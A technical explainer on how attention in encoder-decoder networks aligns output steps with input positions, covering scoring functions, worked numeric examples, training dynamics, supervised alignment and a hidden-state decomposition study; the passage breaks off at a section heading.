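# How attention in encoder-decoder models learns to point at input positions, and when the alignment fails

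## What does it mean for attention to point at a position?

An encoder-decoder is a neural network that converts one sequence into another, such as an English sentence into a French one, a recording into text, or text into speech. The encoder turns the input into a sequence of vectors, and the decoder produces the output one step at a time, based partly on its earlier output. At each step, attention assigns a weight to every input position and gives the decoder the weighted average of the encoder's vectors. In a trained translation model, most of the weight tends to fall on the input words that correspond to the next output word, which is why people describe attention as pointing. The correspondence between output steps and input positions is called the alignment.

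In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (2014), Sutskever, Vinyals and Le translated sentences without attention. They used recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and update a vector called the hidden state at each step. The decoder received only the encoder's hidden state after the last word, so a fifty-word sentence had to fit into a vector of the same size as a five-word one. Their network learned much better when they fed it the source sentence backwards. Reversal leaves the average distance between a word and its translation unchanged, but it brings the first few source words close to the first few target words, which made the start of training easier.

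The single vector was a bottleneck. Pouget-Abadie and colleagues reported in *Overcoming the Curse of Sentence Length for Neural Machine Translation* (2014) that such models worked well up to about twenty words and had difficulty beyond that. *On the Properties of Neural Machine Translation* (2014) suggests that this happens because a network that must compress a sentence of any length into one vector may "sacrifice" some of its topics to retain others. One long test sentence about doctors' admitting privileges ended with "based on his status as a health care worker at a hospital". A fixed-vector model translated this as "en fonction de son état de santé" (based on his state of health).

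### Score, softmax, context vector

That mistranslation comes from *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014), which removed the bottleneck by keeping all the encoder's states. The encoder has two recurrent networks, one running forwards through the sentence and the other backwards. The state at each position combines the states of both networks, so it summarises the whole sentence with an emphasis on nearby words.

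Write h_t for the encoder state at input position t, with T positions in all, and h_s for the decoder state at output step s. The first computation produces an alignment score a_st, a number for how well step s matches position t. Bahdanau and colleagues used an additive score, which is a small neural network with one hidden layer:

a_st = vᵀ tanh(W h_{s−1} + U h_t)

Training sets the vector v and the matrices W and U. The decoder state carries the index s−1 because the model needs the context vector before it can compute the state for step s. Luong, Pham and Manning (2015), in *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*, compared this form with two simpler ones that use the current decoder state. One is the plain dot product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results:

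a_st = h_s · h_t

Attention can score an input position by taking the dot product of the encoder and decoder states, or by putting a learned matrix between them. The dot product has no parameters of its own, so the encoder and decoder must learn states that match each other directly.

Next, a softmax turns the scores of one decoder step into attention weights. It exponentiates each score and divides by the total over all encoder positions:

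α_st = exp(a_st) / (exp(a_s1) + … + exp(a_sT))

The context vector is the sum of the encoder states, each multiplied by its weight:

c_s = α_s1 h_1 + … + α_sT h_T

The decoder combines c_s with its own state to predict the next output word.

Suppose a decoder translating "the green field" into French is about to write "champ" ("field"). Real states have hundreds of entries, but this example uses two. The decoder state is (1, 1), and we use the dot product.

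| Input word | Encoder state | Score | exp(score) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (2, −2) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.042 |
| green | (0, 1) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.114 |
| field | (1, 2) | 3 | 20.09 | 0.844 |

The exponentials add up to 23.80, and dividing each by that total gives the weights in the last column. The context vector is 0.042 × (2, −2) + 0.114 × (0, 1) + 0.844 × (1, 2), or about (0.93, 1.72), which is close to the state for "field". The weights depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding 10 to all three scores would not change them. Doubling the scores would widen the gaps and raise the weight on "field" to 0.98.

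Bahdanau and colleagues found that attention greatly improved English–French translation. They measured BLEU, which scores the overlap between a machine's translation and a human one from 0 to 100. When trained on sentences of up to fifty words, the fixed-vector model, which had no attention, scored 17.82 and the attention model scored 26.75. An attention model trained only on sentences of up to thirty words still scored 21.50, higher than the fixed-vector model trained on sentences of up to fifty.

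### A soft pointer, and a pointer as output

Attention assigns a weight to every input position, whereas a pointer in a computer program holds a single address. The weights are positive and sum to 1, so they form a probability distribution over input positions. Bahdanau and colleagues interpret α_st as the probability that output word s translates input word t. Under this interpretation, the context vector is the expected encoder state over the possible alignments.

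Translation sometimes requires this blend. The French for "the man" is "l'homme", and the choice among "le", "la", "les" and "l'" depends on the noun that follows. Linking the French article only to "the" would leave out that noun, but spreading weight over both English words includes it. Blending also suits training by gradient descent, because a small change in any score changes the context vector smoothly. Picking a single position breaks this smoothness, and Luong and colleagues point out that such "hard" attention needs more complicated methods, such as reinforcement learning.

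A weight of 0.84 on the third position means that the decoder received mostly the third vector. In a recurrent encoder, that vector also contains some information about the other words.

A pointer network uses its attention weights as its output. In *Pointer Networks*, Vinyals, Fortunato and Jaitly (2015) designed a network for problems whose answer is a list of input items, such as the convex hull of a set of points, meaning the corners of the smallest convex polygon that contains them all. An ordinary decoder chooses from a fixed vocabulary, which does not work if the number of possible answers grows with the input. They had first added ordinary attention to a recurrent network and saw the weights "pointing" at the correct answer. So they kept the additive score and the softmax, dropped the weighted sum, and used the softmax over input positions as the prediction. The input item at the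 chosen position became the decoder's next input.

On hulls of fifty points, the network without attention found the exact answer in 1.9% of cases, the network with ordinary attention did so in 38.9%, and the pointer network did so in 72.6%. A pointer network trained on five to fifty points also ran on larger sets, though its exact accuracy fell to 50.3% at a hundred points and 1.3% at five hundred. Its polygons still covered 99.2% of the true area at five hundred points, so most of the errors must have been small.

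The two mechanisms share nearly all their code but are trained differently. *A Structural Model for Contextual Code Changes* (2020) explains that every step of a pointer network has a label, which is the position it should have chosen. Attention weights are internal to the model, and training checks only the word the decoder then predicts, so a given set of weights is usually neither correct nor incorrect.

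### Content and location

The scores so far come from comparing the decoder state with each encoder state. This is content-based attention. An older mechanism ignores the encoder states altogether when it sets the weights. Alex Graves, in *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks* (2013), trained a network to produce handwriting from typed text. The pen trace was on average twenty-five times as long as the text, and nobody had marked which pen movements belonged to which letter. At each pen step the network placed a set of bell-shaped windows over the text. Leaving out a scale factor, a single window centred at κ_s gives character t the weight

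exp(−β (κ_s − t)²)

where β sets how narrow the window is. The centre moves by κ_s = κ_{s−1} + exp(κ̂_s), with κ̂_s an output of the network. An exponential is always positive, so the window can only slide forwards, and the network learns how far to slide it. Graves found these offsets essential for lining up text and pen. His weights did not have to sum to 1, unlike those of a softmax. For translation, Bahdanau and colleagues considered the one-way movement a severe limitation, since a translation often has to reorder words.

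*Neural Turing Machines* (Graves, Wayne and Danihelka, 2014) popularized the names "content-based" and "location-based". It describes a network attached to a memory of numbered slots. For each access, the network produces a key vector and compares it with every slot to get a content-based weighting. A gate between 0 and 1 then mixes this weighting with the one from the previous access, and a shift moves the result by some number of slots. With the gate at 1 and no shift, the network looks things up by content. It steps through the memory regardless of what the slots contain when the gate is 0 and the shift is one slot. It can also find a slot by its content and then access the one beside it.

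Graves and colleagues add that content-based addressing is strictly more general than location-based addressing, because the content of a slot can include its location. They still built in a location mechanism because some forms of generalisation in their experiments depended on it. In translation and speech, a content-based score can likewise follow position if the encoder states contain it, but a trained network may not do so on inputs unlike those it has seen.

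*Attention-Based Models for Speech Recognition* (Chorowski, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2015) defines the distinction by what the attention weights at each decoder step depend on. The possible inputs are the decoder state, the previous step's weights and the encoder states. Content-based attention leaves out the previous weights, so identical encoder states receive identical scores wherever they occur in the input. Location-based attention leaves out the encoder states, so for speech it would have to predict the distance to the next phoneme from the decoder state alone. The team expected this to be hard because the distance varies so much. Hybrid attention, which includes the paper's own location-aware attention, uses all three inputs.

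The meaning of "location-based" varies a little between papers. Cho, Courville and Bengio, in *Describing Multimedia Content using Attention-based Encoder--Decoder Networks* (2015), reserve it for mechanisms that return a coordinate or an offset directly. Luong and colleagues used it for weights computed from the decoder state alone, as softmax(W h_s), with one row of W for each position up to a maximum length. This crude version raised their English–German BLEU score from 14.0 to 16.8, although the decoder state does contain a summary of the source sentence. They also built a hybrid that predicts a position from the decoder state and multiplies the content-based weights by a bell curve centred there.

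### Queries, keys, values and heads

In a recurrent model with dot-product attention, the encoder state h_t does two jobs: the decoder state matches against it, and it is also what the decoder receives. The Transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced, separates them. Three learned matrices produce a query from each decoder state, and a key and a value from each encoder state. The score compares query with key, and the context vector is a weighted sum of values:

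a_st = (q_s · k_t) / √d_k

Here d_k is the number of entries in a key. The division keeps the softmax from saturating. If the entries of q and k are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d_k, so with 64 entries a typical score would have a magnitude of around 8 without the division. Differences that large between scores put almost all the weight on one position and leave the gradient close to zero.

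Attention from decoder to encoder is called cross-attention, while in self-attention the positions of one sequence attend to each other. A Transformer runs several attention computations in parallel, called heads, each with its own query, key and value matrices. The original model had eight heads of 64 dimensions in each of six decoder layers, which gives 48 sets of cross-attention weights for every output step. Vaswani and colleagues used several heads because a single head has to average over everything it attends to. Getting one alignment from a Transformer therefore requires choosing a head or a way of combining heads.

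### Where the order comes from

Suppose the three finished encoder states for "the green field" reach the attention mechanism in the order field, the, green. Each score depends on one encoder state and the decoder state, so the scores become 3, 0 and 1. The exponentials still add up to 23.80, and the weights become 0.844, 0.042 and 0.114. Each weight moves with its state, so the context vector is a sum of the same three products and is still (0.93, 1.72). The decoder receives only this sum, so the reordering doesn't change what it receives.

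This property is called permutation invariance. *Algebraic Positional Encodings* (2023) states that reordering the keys in dot-product attention does not change the result, provided each value stays with its key. The same is true of additive attention, because it also scores one position at a time. Vinyals, Bengio and Kudlur (2015), in *Order Matters*, chose content-based attention for this reason, because they wanted a network whose input was a set. They also noted that a sequence can be represented as a set by pairing each word with its position. For example, the set {(I, 1), (like, 2), (cats, 3)} determines the sentence "I like cats" regardless of the order of the pairs.

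Adding self-attention layers to the encoder does not help by itself. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) states that permuting the input of a Transformer without position information permutes its output in the same way. Such an encoder would turn "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" into the same three vectors in a different order, and for any given decoder state, cross-attention would return the same context vector for both. In the decoder's self-attention, a mask hides later steps from earlier ones, and *Transformer Dissection* (2019) shows that this mask makes the computation sensitive to order. The mask may let the decoder track its position in the output, but it adds no order information to the encoder's keys.

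So order has to enter through either the attention scores, as with Luong's bell curve, or the encoder states. The states can encode order in three known ways, the oldest of which is recurrence. A recurrent encoder computes each state by updating the previous one, so the same word produces a different state at position 2 than at position 9.

Transformers add a positional encoding, a vector that differs from position to position, to each word vector at the input. Vaswani and colleagues built these encodings from sines and cosines with wavelengths from 2π to 10,000 · 2π positions. For a fixed distance k, the encoding of position p + k is a linear function of the encoding of p, and they hypothesised that this would make it easy to attend by relative position. In his lecture note *Machine Learning* (2025), however, Kyunghyun Cho finds added encodings well suited to absolute positions and closeness,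 but poorly suited to other relative patterns.

The edges of the input are the third carrier, though they were not designed to be. *Segmental Attention Decoding With Long Form Acoustic Encodings* (Swietojanski, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies speech recognisers whose encoder computes each vector from a limited stretch of surrounding audio. There is no audio before the start of a recording or after its end, so vectors near the edges look different from those in the middle. The decoder learns to use these differences as anchors for the order of everything between. It came to depend on the edges even though the encoder had relative positional encodings at its input. When the same stretch of speech comes from the middle of a long recording, the anchors are missing, and the decoder repeats text and fails to stop.

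### The shapes of attention matrices

An attention matrix stacks the weights of all decoder steps, with one row per output step and one column per input position. The pattern of weights shows the kind of alignment. In *Understanding How Encoder-Decoder Architectures Attend*, Aitken, Cao and colleagues (2021) trained small networks on artificial tasks that produce the basic patterns.

In the simplest task, the network replaces each letter with its number in the alphabet, so B, A, C, A, D becomes 2, 1, 3, 1, 4. Output step s needs input position s, so the large weights run down the diagonal from top left to bottom right. If the network must write the numbers in reverse order, step 1 needs the last position and the large weights run along the other diagonal. In each task, the matrix is the same for every input of a given length.

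To sort B, C, A, D alphabetically, the decoder needs to attend to positions 3, 1, 2 and 4 in turn. Each row and column of the attention matrix has one large weight, as in the diagonal case, but these weights form a permutation that changes with the letters. The average matrix over many inputs therefore doesn't resemble the matrix for any single input.

Real tasks mostly fall between these shapes. For English and French, Bahdanau and colleagues found strong weights along the diagonal, with local departures where the languages order adjectives and nouns differently. Speech and handwriting give monotonic alignments, which never move backwards in the input, but the input and output differ greatly in length. In Graves's handwriting network, about twenty-five successive rows point at roughly the same character before the weight moves on, so the matrix resembles a staircase. Speech recognition instead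 has many columns of audio for each row of text.

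## How does a network learn an alignment that nobody labels?

Before neural networks, translation systems computed word alignments as a separate step. *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (2022) explains that Moses, one such system, used the aligned words to build the phrase tables it translated from. An attention model has no such step. It trains on pairs of inputs and outputs, and training adjusts all its parameters together to make the correct output words more probable. The loss L for one output word is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that word. The loss has no term for input positions, so an alignment can form only through the effect of the attention weights on the predicted word.

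### The gradient on one score

Gradient descent changes each number in the network slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. To find that direction for an alignment score, take a single decoder step and drop its index s, so that the scores are a_1 to a_T, the weights are α_1 to α_T and the context vector is c. Raising one score a_t raises its own weight and lowers all the others:

∂α_t/∂a_t = α_t (1 − α_t), and ∂α_j/∂a_t = −α_j α_t for every other position j

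Multiplying each of these changes by its encoder state and adding them up gives the change in the context vector:

∂c/∂a_t = α_t h_t − α_t (α_1 h_1 + … + α_T h_T) = α_t (h_t − c)

A higher score therefore moves the context vector towards that position's encoder state. With the encoder states held fixed, the loss depends on the score only through c, so the chain rule gives

∂L/∂a_t = α_t (h_t − c) · ∂L/∂c

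The vector ∂L/∂c points in the direction that raises the loss fastest. If moving the context towards h_t lowers the loss, the dot product is negative, and gradient descent raises the score because it subtracts the gradient. In *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) derive the same rule for Transformers, with the value vector in place of h_t. They describe it as an advantage, meaning that a score rises if its position is more useful than the current weighted average of all positions and falls if it is less useful.

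In the "the green field" example, training starts with all three scores at 0, so each weight is 1/3. With the same encoder states as before, the context vector is (1, 0.33). Suppose that the decoder should write "champ", that the only other candidate is "le", and that the half-trained output layer gives "champ" the probability 1/(1 + exp(−c₂)), where c₂ is the second entry of the context vector. This probability is 0.58, and ∂L/∂c is (0, −0.417). The last two columns show the result of one step of size 1.

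| Input word | h_t − c | Gradient on score | New score | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (1, −2.33) | 0.325 | −0.325 | 0.235 |
| green | (−1, 0.67) | −0.093 | 0.093 | 0.356 |
| field | (0, 1.67) | −0.232 | 0.232 | 0.409 |

With the new weights, the probability of "champ" is 0.67. The score of "green" has also gone up, because "green" is still better than the average. Once c₂ passes 1, "green" will be worse than the average and its score will start to fall.

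The formula also implies that a position with a weight near zero gets almost no gradient, however useful its encoder state would be. *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (2025) notes that the scores stop changing when all positions are equally useful or when one position already has all the weight. If the output layer cannot yet use the context vector, ∂L/∂c does not indicate which position is right.

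*Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that the update has the same form as the one in REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method that favours choices with above-average reward. REINFORCE estimates the average from sampled choices, but soft attention computes it exactly because every position contributes to the context vector.

In a real network, the scores are computed from matrices and hidden states, and the gradient passes on to both. All words in all sentences share the same matrices, so training cannot set each score separately. A change that improves the alignment of one sentence can make the alignment of another worse.

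### Words first, positions later

An encoder state is useful to the decoder only if the decoder can predict the correct output word from it. *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns* (Snell, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) therefore proposes that training has two stages. While the attention weights are still nearly uniform, the model learns which output words tend to occur with which input words. Later, it learns to attend to an input word when the correct output is a word it already associates with that input word.

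They tested this on recurrent translation models. They measured word knowledge as the probability the model would give the correct output word if all the attention weight were on a single input position. They then trained a model with its attention weights frozen at uniform, so it could not learn an alignment, and compared its word knowledge with the attention of a normally trained model. On a German–English dataset, the normal model's most attended position ranked in the top 5% by the frozen model's word knowledge for 36% of output words. In a sentence of up to twenty words, the top 5% is the single best position. The figure would be 7% by chance, and it is 55% when the word knowledge comes from a model trained with normal attention. So the frozen model had learned a good part of what the alignment needs, though far from all of it.

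The source of this knowledge is co-occurrence. Snell and colleagues analysed a simplified model that averages the input word vectors and ignores word order. They proved that, with very large word vectors, the probability of output word o given input word i starts to change at a rate of

2 (C_io − the average of C_io′ over all output words o′)

Here C_io is a count that grows by 1/L whenever i and o occur in the same sentence pair, where L is the number of input words. IBM Model 1, a word-alignment method from 1993, starts from the same table of counts.

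Suppose the training data are only "the field / le champ" and "the cat / le chat". "Field" has a count of 1/2 with "le" and 1/2 with "champ", so half of its total goes to "champ". "The" has a count of 1 with "le" and 1/2 each with "champ" and "chat", so a quarter of its total goes to "champ". From these shares, IBM Model 1 gives the alignment of "champ" with "field" a probability of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25), or two thirds, which it could not learn from either sentence pair alone.

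Snell and colleagues also built a task in which the first stage should be impossible. The network had to copy its input, and every input contained the same forty words in a different order, so each input word occurred equally often with every output word. Across twenty runs with different random starting values, the network learned more slowly, and in some runs it never learned to copy. When each input had forty words from a vocabulary of sixty, it succeeded in all twenty runs. The failures on the first task matched the theory's prediction but surprised one of the researchers, who had expected the task to be easy.

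Still, some runs learned to copy without help from co-occurrence, apparently because of their random starting values. The team collected starting values that had led a single attention head to succeed or fail, then used them to start eight heads in one model. The model usually failed with eight bad starts, but one good start was usually enough for it to learn the task. Eight heads with random starts almost always learned it. A single head can represent copying, so the additional heads helped by giving training more chances of a good start.

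The rule that attention goes to the word with the best translation has exceptions. Snell and colleagues constructed a case with three output words and three positions. The first position alone gives the correct word a probability of 1/3, and each of the other two alone gives it less than 1%. But those two rule out different wrong words, so an equal blend of them gives the correct word a probability of 0.86. The best weights therefore leave out the position that is best by itself. The gradient leads to a useful context vector, whether or not the weights match the alignment a person would draw.

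*Language Modeling, Lexical Translation, Reordering* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2021) reports a similar order of learning in full translation models. The models first learned which output sentences are plausible in the target language, then came close to translating word by word, and only later learned more complicated reordering. The pattern held for several models and language pairs. It fits the two-stage account, but it does not show that word knowledge caused the attention to form, because it only describes what the models could do.

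### What is proved for simplified models

*On the Dynamics of Training Attention Models* (Lu, Mao and Nayak, 2020) studies a classifier instead of a translator. Each sentence contains one topic word, which determines the correct label, and m other words that occur much less often in the data. The model scores each word against one fixed query, averages the word vectors with the resulting weights, and passes the average to a classifier. All scores start near zero.

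Assuming that the other words barely change during training, they proved a relation between the topic word's score a and the length of its vector v (up to a constant factor):

‖v‖² = 2 (a + (exp(a) − 1)/m)

The relation holds for any classifier, and it means that a word's score and the length of its vector grow together. A higher score gives the word vector a larger share of the gradient, and a longer vector makes the word more useful, which raises the score again. Lu and colleagues also proved that, for a fixed linear classifier whose label vectors are linearly independent, the model ends up attending to the topic word in every sentence and the loss approaches zero. Agarwal and colleagues describe the same feedback loop for queries and values in a Transformer layer, but they do not prove that it leads to the right alignment.

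The loop can also run backwards. If the topic word's vector starts out pointing the wrong way, the word harms the prediction more than the average word does, so its score falls and its vector gets less training. In one of Lu and colleagues' runs, the score and vector took about 370 epochs (passes through the training data) to begin reinforcing each other.

*Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (Han and Ghoshdastidar, 2026) gives a stricter result about the order of learning. A one-head Transformer has to learn to decide whether a sequence contains a particular symbol, which is not specified in advance. The paper proves that if training starts from uniform attention, takes one step on the attention parameters and then trains only the output layer, it fails for at least one choice of symbol. Training the output layer for one step first, then taking one large attention step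 and training the output layer further, brings the loss as low as desired for every symbol. Until the output layer treats the symbols differently, the attention parameters get no signal about which one matters. With fifty symbols, the attention-first schedule reached 76% accuracy and the output-first schedule reached 100%.

*Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* (2025) proves a related result, again for a classifier. A single gradient step shifts each word's vector along the output direction in proportion to how strongly the word predicts the label in the training data. As in Snell and colleagues' simplified model, the network learns word statistics before its attention becomes selective.

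How long all this takes is the subject of Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*. In their toy model, one of T input vectors, always at the same position, determines the answer, and the network must learn both where to look and which linear map to apply. The scores are free parameters. At the start the relevant position gets a weight of 1/T, so the map learns slowly, and the scores receive no signal at all until the map has begun to learn. After that, each speeds up the other. For inputs with d entries, the time needed to reduce the loss to a fraction 1 − ε of its initial value is about

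(√d · T / 2) · ln(ε · √d · T)

Doubling the length of the input therefore slightly more than doubles the wait.

These proofs show that this kind of learning can work and that it tends to start slowly and then accelerate. But they concern a single layer with one output per input, not a full encoder-decoder, and several of them fix parameters that a real model would train.

### Plateaus and sudden jumps in trained networks

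The same pattern appears in small but complete Transformers. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained one to add neighbouring numbers in a list, so that each output depends on two known input positions. The loss stayed almost flat for many steps and then dropped suddenly. The attention changed more gradually. Between steps 50 and 150, while the loss hardly moved, the share of attention on the correct positions was already rising. The alignment was therefore forming before the sudden drop, which the loss curve alone would not reveal.

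When Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention on the correct positions by 10 from the first step, the network learned faster, and when they multiplied it by 0.2 or 0.5, the plateau became much longer. They also gave a new network the attention parameters and input vectors from a trained one and trained only the rest, and the plateau disappeared. Supplying a trained feedforward layer did not have this effect. These experiments show that much of the delay occurs because the attention pattern forms slowly, at least on this kind of task.

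This last finding does not fully fit the toy models, in which attention learns only after the layers that follow it. This may be because the network with the finished feedforward layer still had to learn the value and output matrices inside its attention layer, which do part of what the output layer does in the toy models. The order of learning can also depend on the number of heads. Han and Ghoshdastidar found that attention lagged behind the output in all six of their tasks, but on the one task with four heads, training the attention alone did as well as their three-step schedule. They suggest that some of the heads happened to start with useful output weights, much like Snell and colleagues' good starts.

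The words a model attends to most can change during training. Lu and colleagues trained their classifier on film reviews, where "best" occurred in 128 training sentences, 103 of them positive, and "powerful" in 36, all positive. The model attended more to "best" at first and later shifted to "powerful". Over the whole dataset, attention moved from frequent words to words that predicted the label more reliably. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) describes repeated cycles in which attention concentrates and then spreads out again. Its theory covers a single layer, and experiments on small text datasets show the same pattern.

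Larger models also learn alignments without labels, but usually only in some of their attention heads. *AlignDPO* (2026) studies a decoder-only speech synthesiser. After the synthesiser is trained from scratch, a few of its heads align speech with text almost monotonically.

### Why some alignments come sooner than others

Long inputs slow learning because each position starts with a small weight, and that weight multiplies the gradient on its score. Zucchet and colleagues tested this on two-layer Transformers with ordinary attention and randomly placed relevant items. The plateau grew in proportion to T^0.80, where T is the input length, so doubling the length made the plateau last about 1.7 times as long. The exponent was smaller than in the toy model, and they found that it depends on the optimiser, the architecture and the task. Starting with short examples should help because the correct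 position begins with more weight and has fewer competitors.

Repetition helps for similar reasons. If the relevant item occurs B times in the input, it starts with B times the weight, and the plateau in the same Transformers shrank in proportion to B^0.80. Repeating one particular item across many training examples also shortened the plateau, because the network learned what to do with that item, which improved its attention. However, the benefit was temporary, and in realistic networks this kind of repetition can lead to overfitting. Learning from co-occurrence also requires words to appear in different combinations, or the counts cannot separate them, as in the forty-word copying task.

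A monotonic prior, a built-in preference for moving steadily forwards through the input, reduces the number of positions that compete for attention. In a recording of 500 frames, each frame starts with a weight of 0.002 under uniform attention. If a window limits attention to 20 frames, each frame in the window starts at 0.05, and the correct frame's score gets a gradient 25 times as large for the same error. If the window misses the correct frame, that frame gets almost no weight, and the gradient can hardly correct the mistake.

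Recurrent networks have a bias towards monotonic attention even without a window. Snell and colleagues trained the same model either to copy forty-word sequences or to reorder them by one fixed, random permutation. Both tasks have the same co-occurrence statistics, but copying always reached perfect accuracy within 300 training steps, while the permutation task always failed. The model had the word correspondences it needed but could not learn to produce the right attention scores. Snell and colleagues attribute this failure to the monotonic bias.

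Attention can also learn the wrong alignment if it starts learning too late. In another of Snell and colleagues' experiments, a recurrent classifier with frozen uniform attention had to detect a keyword. Early in training, the encoder state at the keyword was the most informative. After longer training, the last state became the most informative, because the recurrent encoder had learned to carry the information to the end of the sequence. If attention started to learn at that point, the gradient would lead it to the last position instead of the keyword.

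Some speech recognisers have to form the alignment inside the encoder. An Aligner-Encoder reads its first output token from the first encoder position, its second from the second position, and so on, so its self-attention must move the right audio information to each position. *Progressive Alignment Objectives for Aligner-Encoder based ASR* (2026) adds a training objective at an intermediate layer, which aligns the audio with a sequence somewhat longer than the final one. The upper layers then shorten this sequence to its final length. Combined with a second, stabilising loss, this objective improved recognition on two English datasets, especially on long utterances. The alignment seems to be easier to learn when it is split into two smaller steps.

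### Training on known alignments

If the correct alignment is available, training can act on the attention weights directly. The simplest way is to add the loss −log α_r, where r is the correct input position. Its gradient is α_r − 1 on the correct score and α_t on the score of each other position t. For "the green field" with uniform weights, the gradient is −0.67 on "field" and 0.33 on "green". The translation loss gave "field" a gradient of only −0.23 and also raised the score of "green". The supervised gradient remains strong on long inputs, at −0.999 on the correct score with 1,500 positions and uniform weights. This gradient does not depend on ∂L/∂c, so the attention can learn before the output layer has learned anything.

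Wagner, Zusag and Thallinger (2026), in *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable*, applied supervision of this kind to Whisper, OpenAI's encoder-decoder speech recogniser. Some of Whisper's cross-attention heads follow the audio without any training on word timings, but not very accurately. The team chose the ten heads that best matched known timings and averaged their weights. For each output token they built a target g with a 1 for every 20-millisecond frame within the spoken word and a 0 elsewhere. The loss for a token is

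1 − (ā · g) / (‖ā‖ ‖g‖)

where ā is the averaged attention. This is zero when the attention is spread evenly over exactly the right frames. Because the loss applies to the average, individual heads can still specialise in different parts of the sound.

On read speech, the average error at word boundaries fell from 203 milliseconds with the original Whisper to 36 with the new system. On speech with hesitations and repetitions, it fell from 568 to 102 milliseconds. Separate alignment tools, which match a finished transcript to the audio, had errors of 142 to 200 milliseconds on such speech. Wagner and colleagues made two changes besides supervision. They used special tokens to tell the model whether to transcribe hesitations, since attention has no stable target if a sound is sometimes transcribed and sometimes left out, and they detected pauses separately.

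Supervision can do harm if the labels are wrong or too narrow. For example, a label that links a French article only to "the" would push weight away from the noun, which the decoder also needs. *Scaffolding Self-Transduction with Alignment Attention Mask for Aligner-Encoder ASR* (2026) deals with a similar risk in speech recognition by restricting only some heads in one encoder layer. Those heads may attend only within a narrow band around a known alignment between audio and text, while all other heads can still use information from outside the band.

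## When does the alignment depend only on the time step?

Some tasks, such as replacing letters with their numbers in the alphabet, have the same alignment for every input. But a dot-product score compares whole hidden states, which contain information about both the time step and the letters. Aitken and colleagues separated the two to find out which determines the attention weights.

### Splitting the hidden state

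They write each encoder state as a sum of three vectors:

h_t = μ_t + χ_x + Δh_t

The temporal component μ_t is the average encoder state at position t over many inputs. It was estimated from test sequences, leaving out those that had already ended. The input component χ_x belongs to the word x that the encoder has just read. It was estimated by taking the encoder state after every occurrence of x in the test sequences, subtracting the temporal component, and averaging the results. The delta component Δh_t is whatever remains. A decoder state splits in the same way into μ_s + χ_y + Δh_s, where y is the word the decoder has just received, normally its own previous output.

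For example, suppose a hidden state is a single number and the words A and B occur equally often at positions 1 and 2. At position 1 the state is 5 for A and 3 for B, and at position 2 it is 9 for A and 7 for B. Then μ_1 is 4, μ_2 is 8, χ_A is 1, χ_B is −1 and all the deltas are zero. If A produced 11 at position 2 instead of 9, μ_2 would be 9, the input components would be 1.5 and −1.5, and every state would have a delta of 0.5 or −0.5, because A would have a different effect at each position. In a recurrent network, the deltas also contain whatever the state retains about earlier words.

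This split is possible for any network, because the delta component is whatever the other two leave out. It is informative only if some of the parts are small. Aitken and colleagues also trained a network without attention, whose last encoder state had to hold information about the whole sequence. Its states contained so much about earlier words that the deltas were large, and the split revealed little about how the network worked.

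With dot-product attention, the alignment score becomes

a_st = (μ_s + χ_y + Δh_s) · (μ_t + χ_x + Δh_t)

Multiplying this out gives nine dot products, one for each pairing of a decoder part with an encoder part. Only μ_s · μ_t is the same for every input. If the other eight are negligible, the alignment depends only on the time step.

### Two models and a one-to-one task

Aitken and colleagues compared two small models. The recurrent one has an encoder that reads the input in one direction, a recurrent decoder, and plain dot-product attention. Its output layer uses both the context vector and the decoder state.

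The attention-only model has the same cells, but without the recurrent connections. Sine and cosine positional encodings, added to the encoder and decoder inputs, provide information about order. Each encoder state therefore depends only on one word and its position. The output layer uses only the context vector. The team treats this model as a simplified Transformer, although it has no self-attention and only one attention head.

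Both models learned to translate sequences of 15 to 20 words. The words are drawn independently at random from a vocabulary of three, so knowing one word does not help to predict the next. Each input word has one translation, and the output is always as long as the input. Both models translated the test sequences without errors.

After training, the encoder's temporal components trace out an approximate circle as the position advances. The decoder's trace out a similar one, and μ_s is closest to μ_t when s = t. The positional encodings drive this movement in the attention-only model, and the recurrence drives it in the recurrent model. Feeding the trained networks zeros instead of words confirmed this. The resulting states differed from the temporal components by 7% to 8% of their length on average, except in the recurrent model's decoder, where the difference was 19%.

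### From nine products to one

The table shows what becomes of the nine products in the trained networks.

| Decoder part | With μ_t | With χ_x | With Δh_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ_s | large | near zero, because the vectors are almost at right angles | near zero, because Δh_t is small |
| χ_y | small | small | small |
| Δh_s | small | small | small |

The decoder state consists almost entirely of its temporal component, so the two lower rows are small. This fits the task, since the previous output word carries no information about the next one. The attention-only model still translated every word correctly when its decoder received zeros instead of words, so the decoder needs no information beyond the current step.

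In the encoder, the deltas are negligible. Once the temporal component is subtracted, all the states for a given word lie close to its input component, so μ_s · Δh_t is small.

The encoder's input component is not small, because the encoder state has to identify the word. However, the temporal and input components are nearly orthogonal, so μ_s · χ_x is close to zero. Otherwise some words would attract more attention than others, and the weights would shift away from the correct position whenever such a word was nearby. What remains is

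a_st ≈ μ_s · μ_t

The result also holds for some variants of the models. With learned query and key matrices, the temporal components line up after multiplication by those matrices, and their product still dominates the scores. An attention-only model built from ordinary feedforward layers behaves the same way. But with LSTM cells, the recurrent model attended to the last encoder state during the first few output steps, so the encoder must have carried the first words to the end of the input. Training therefore often finds time-step alignment for this task, but it can also find other solutions.

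### How the correct word gets through

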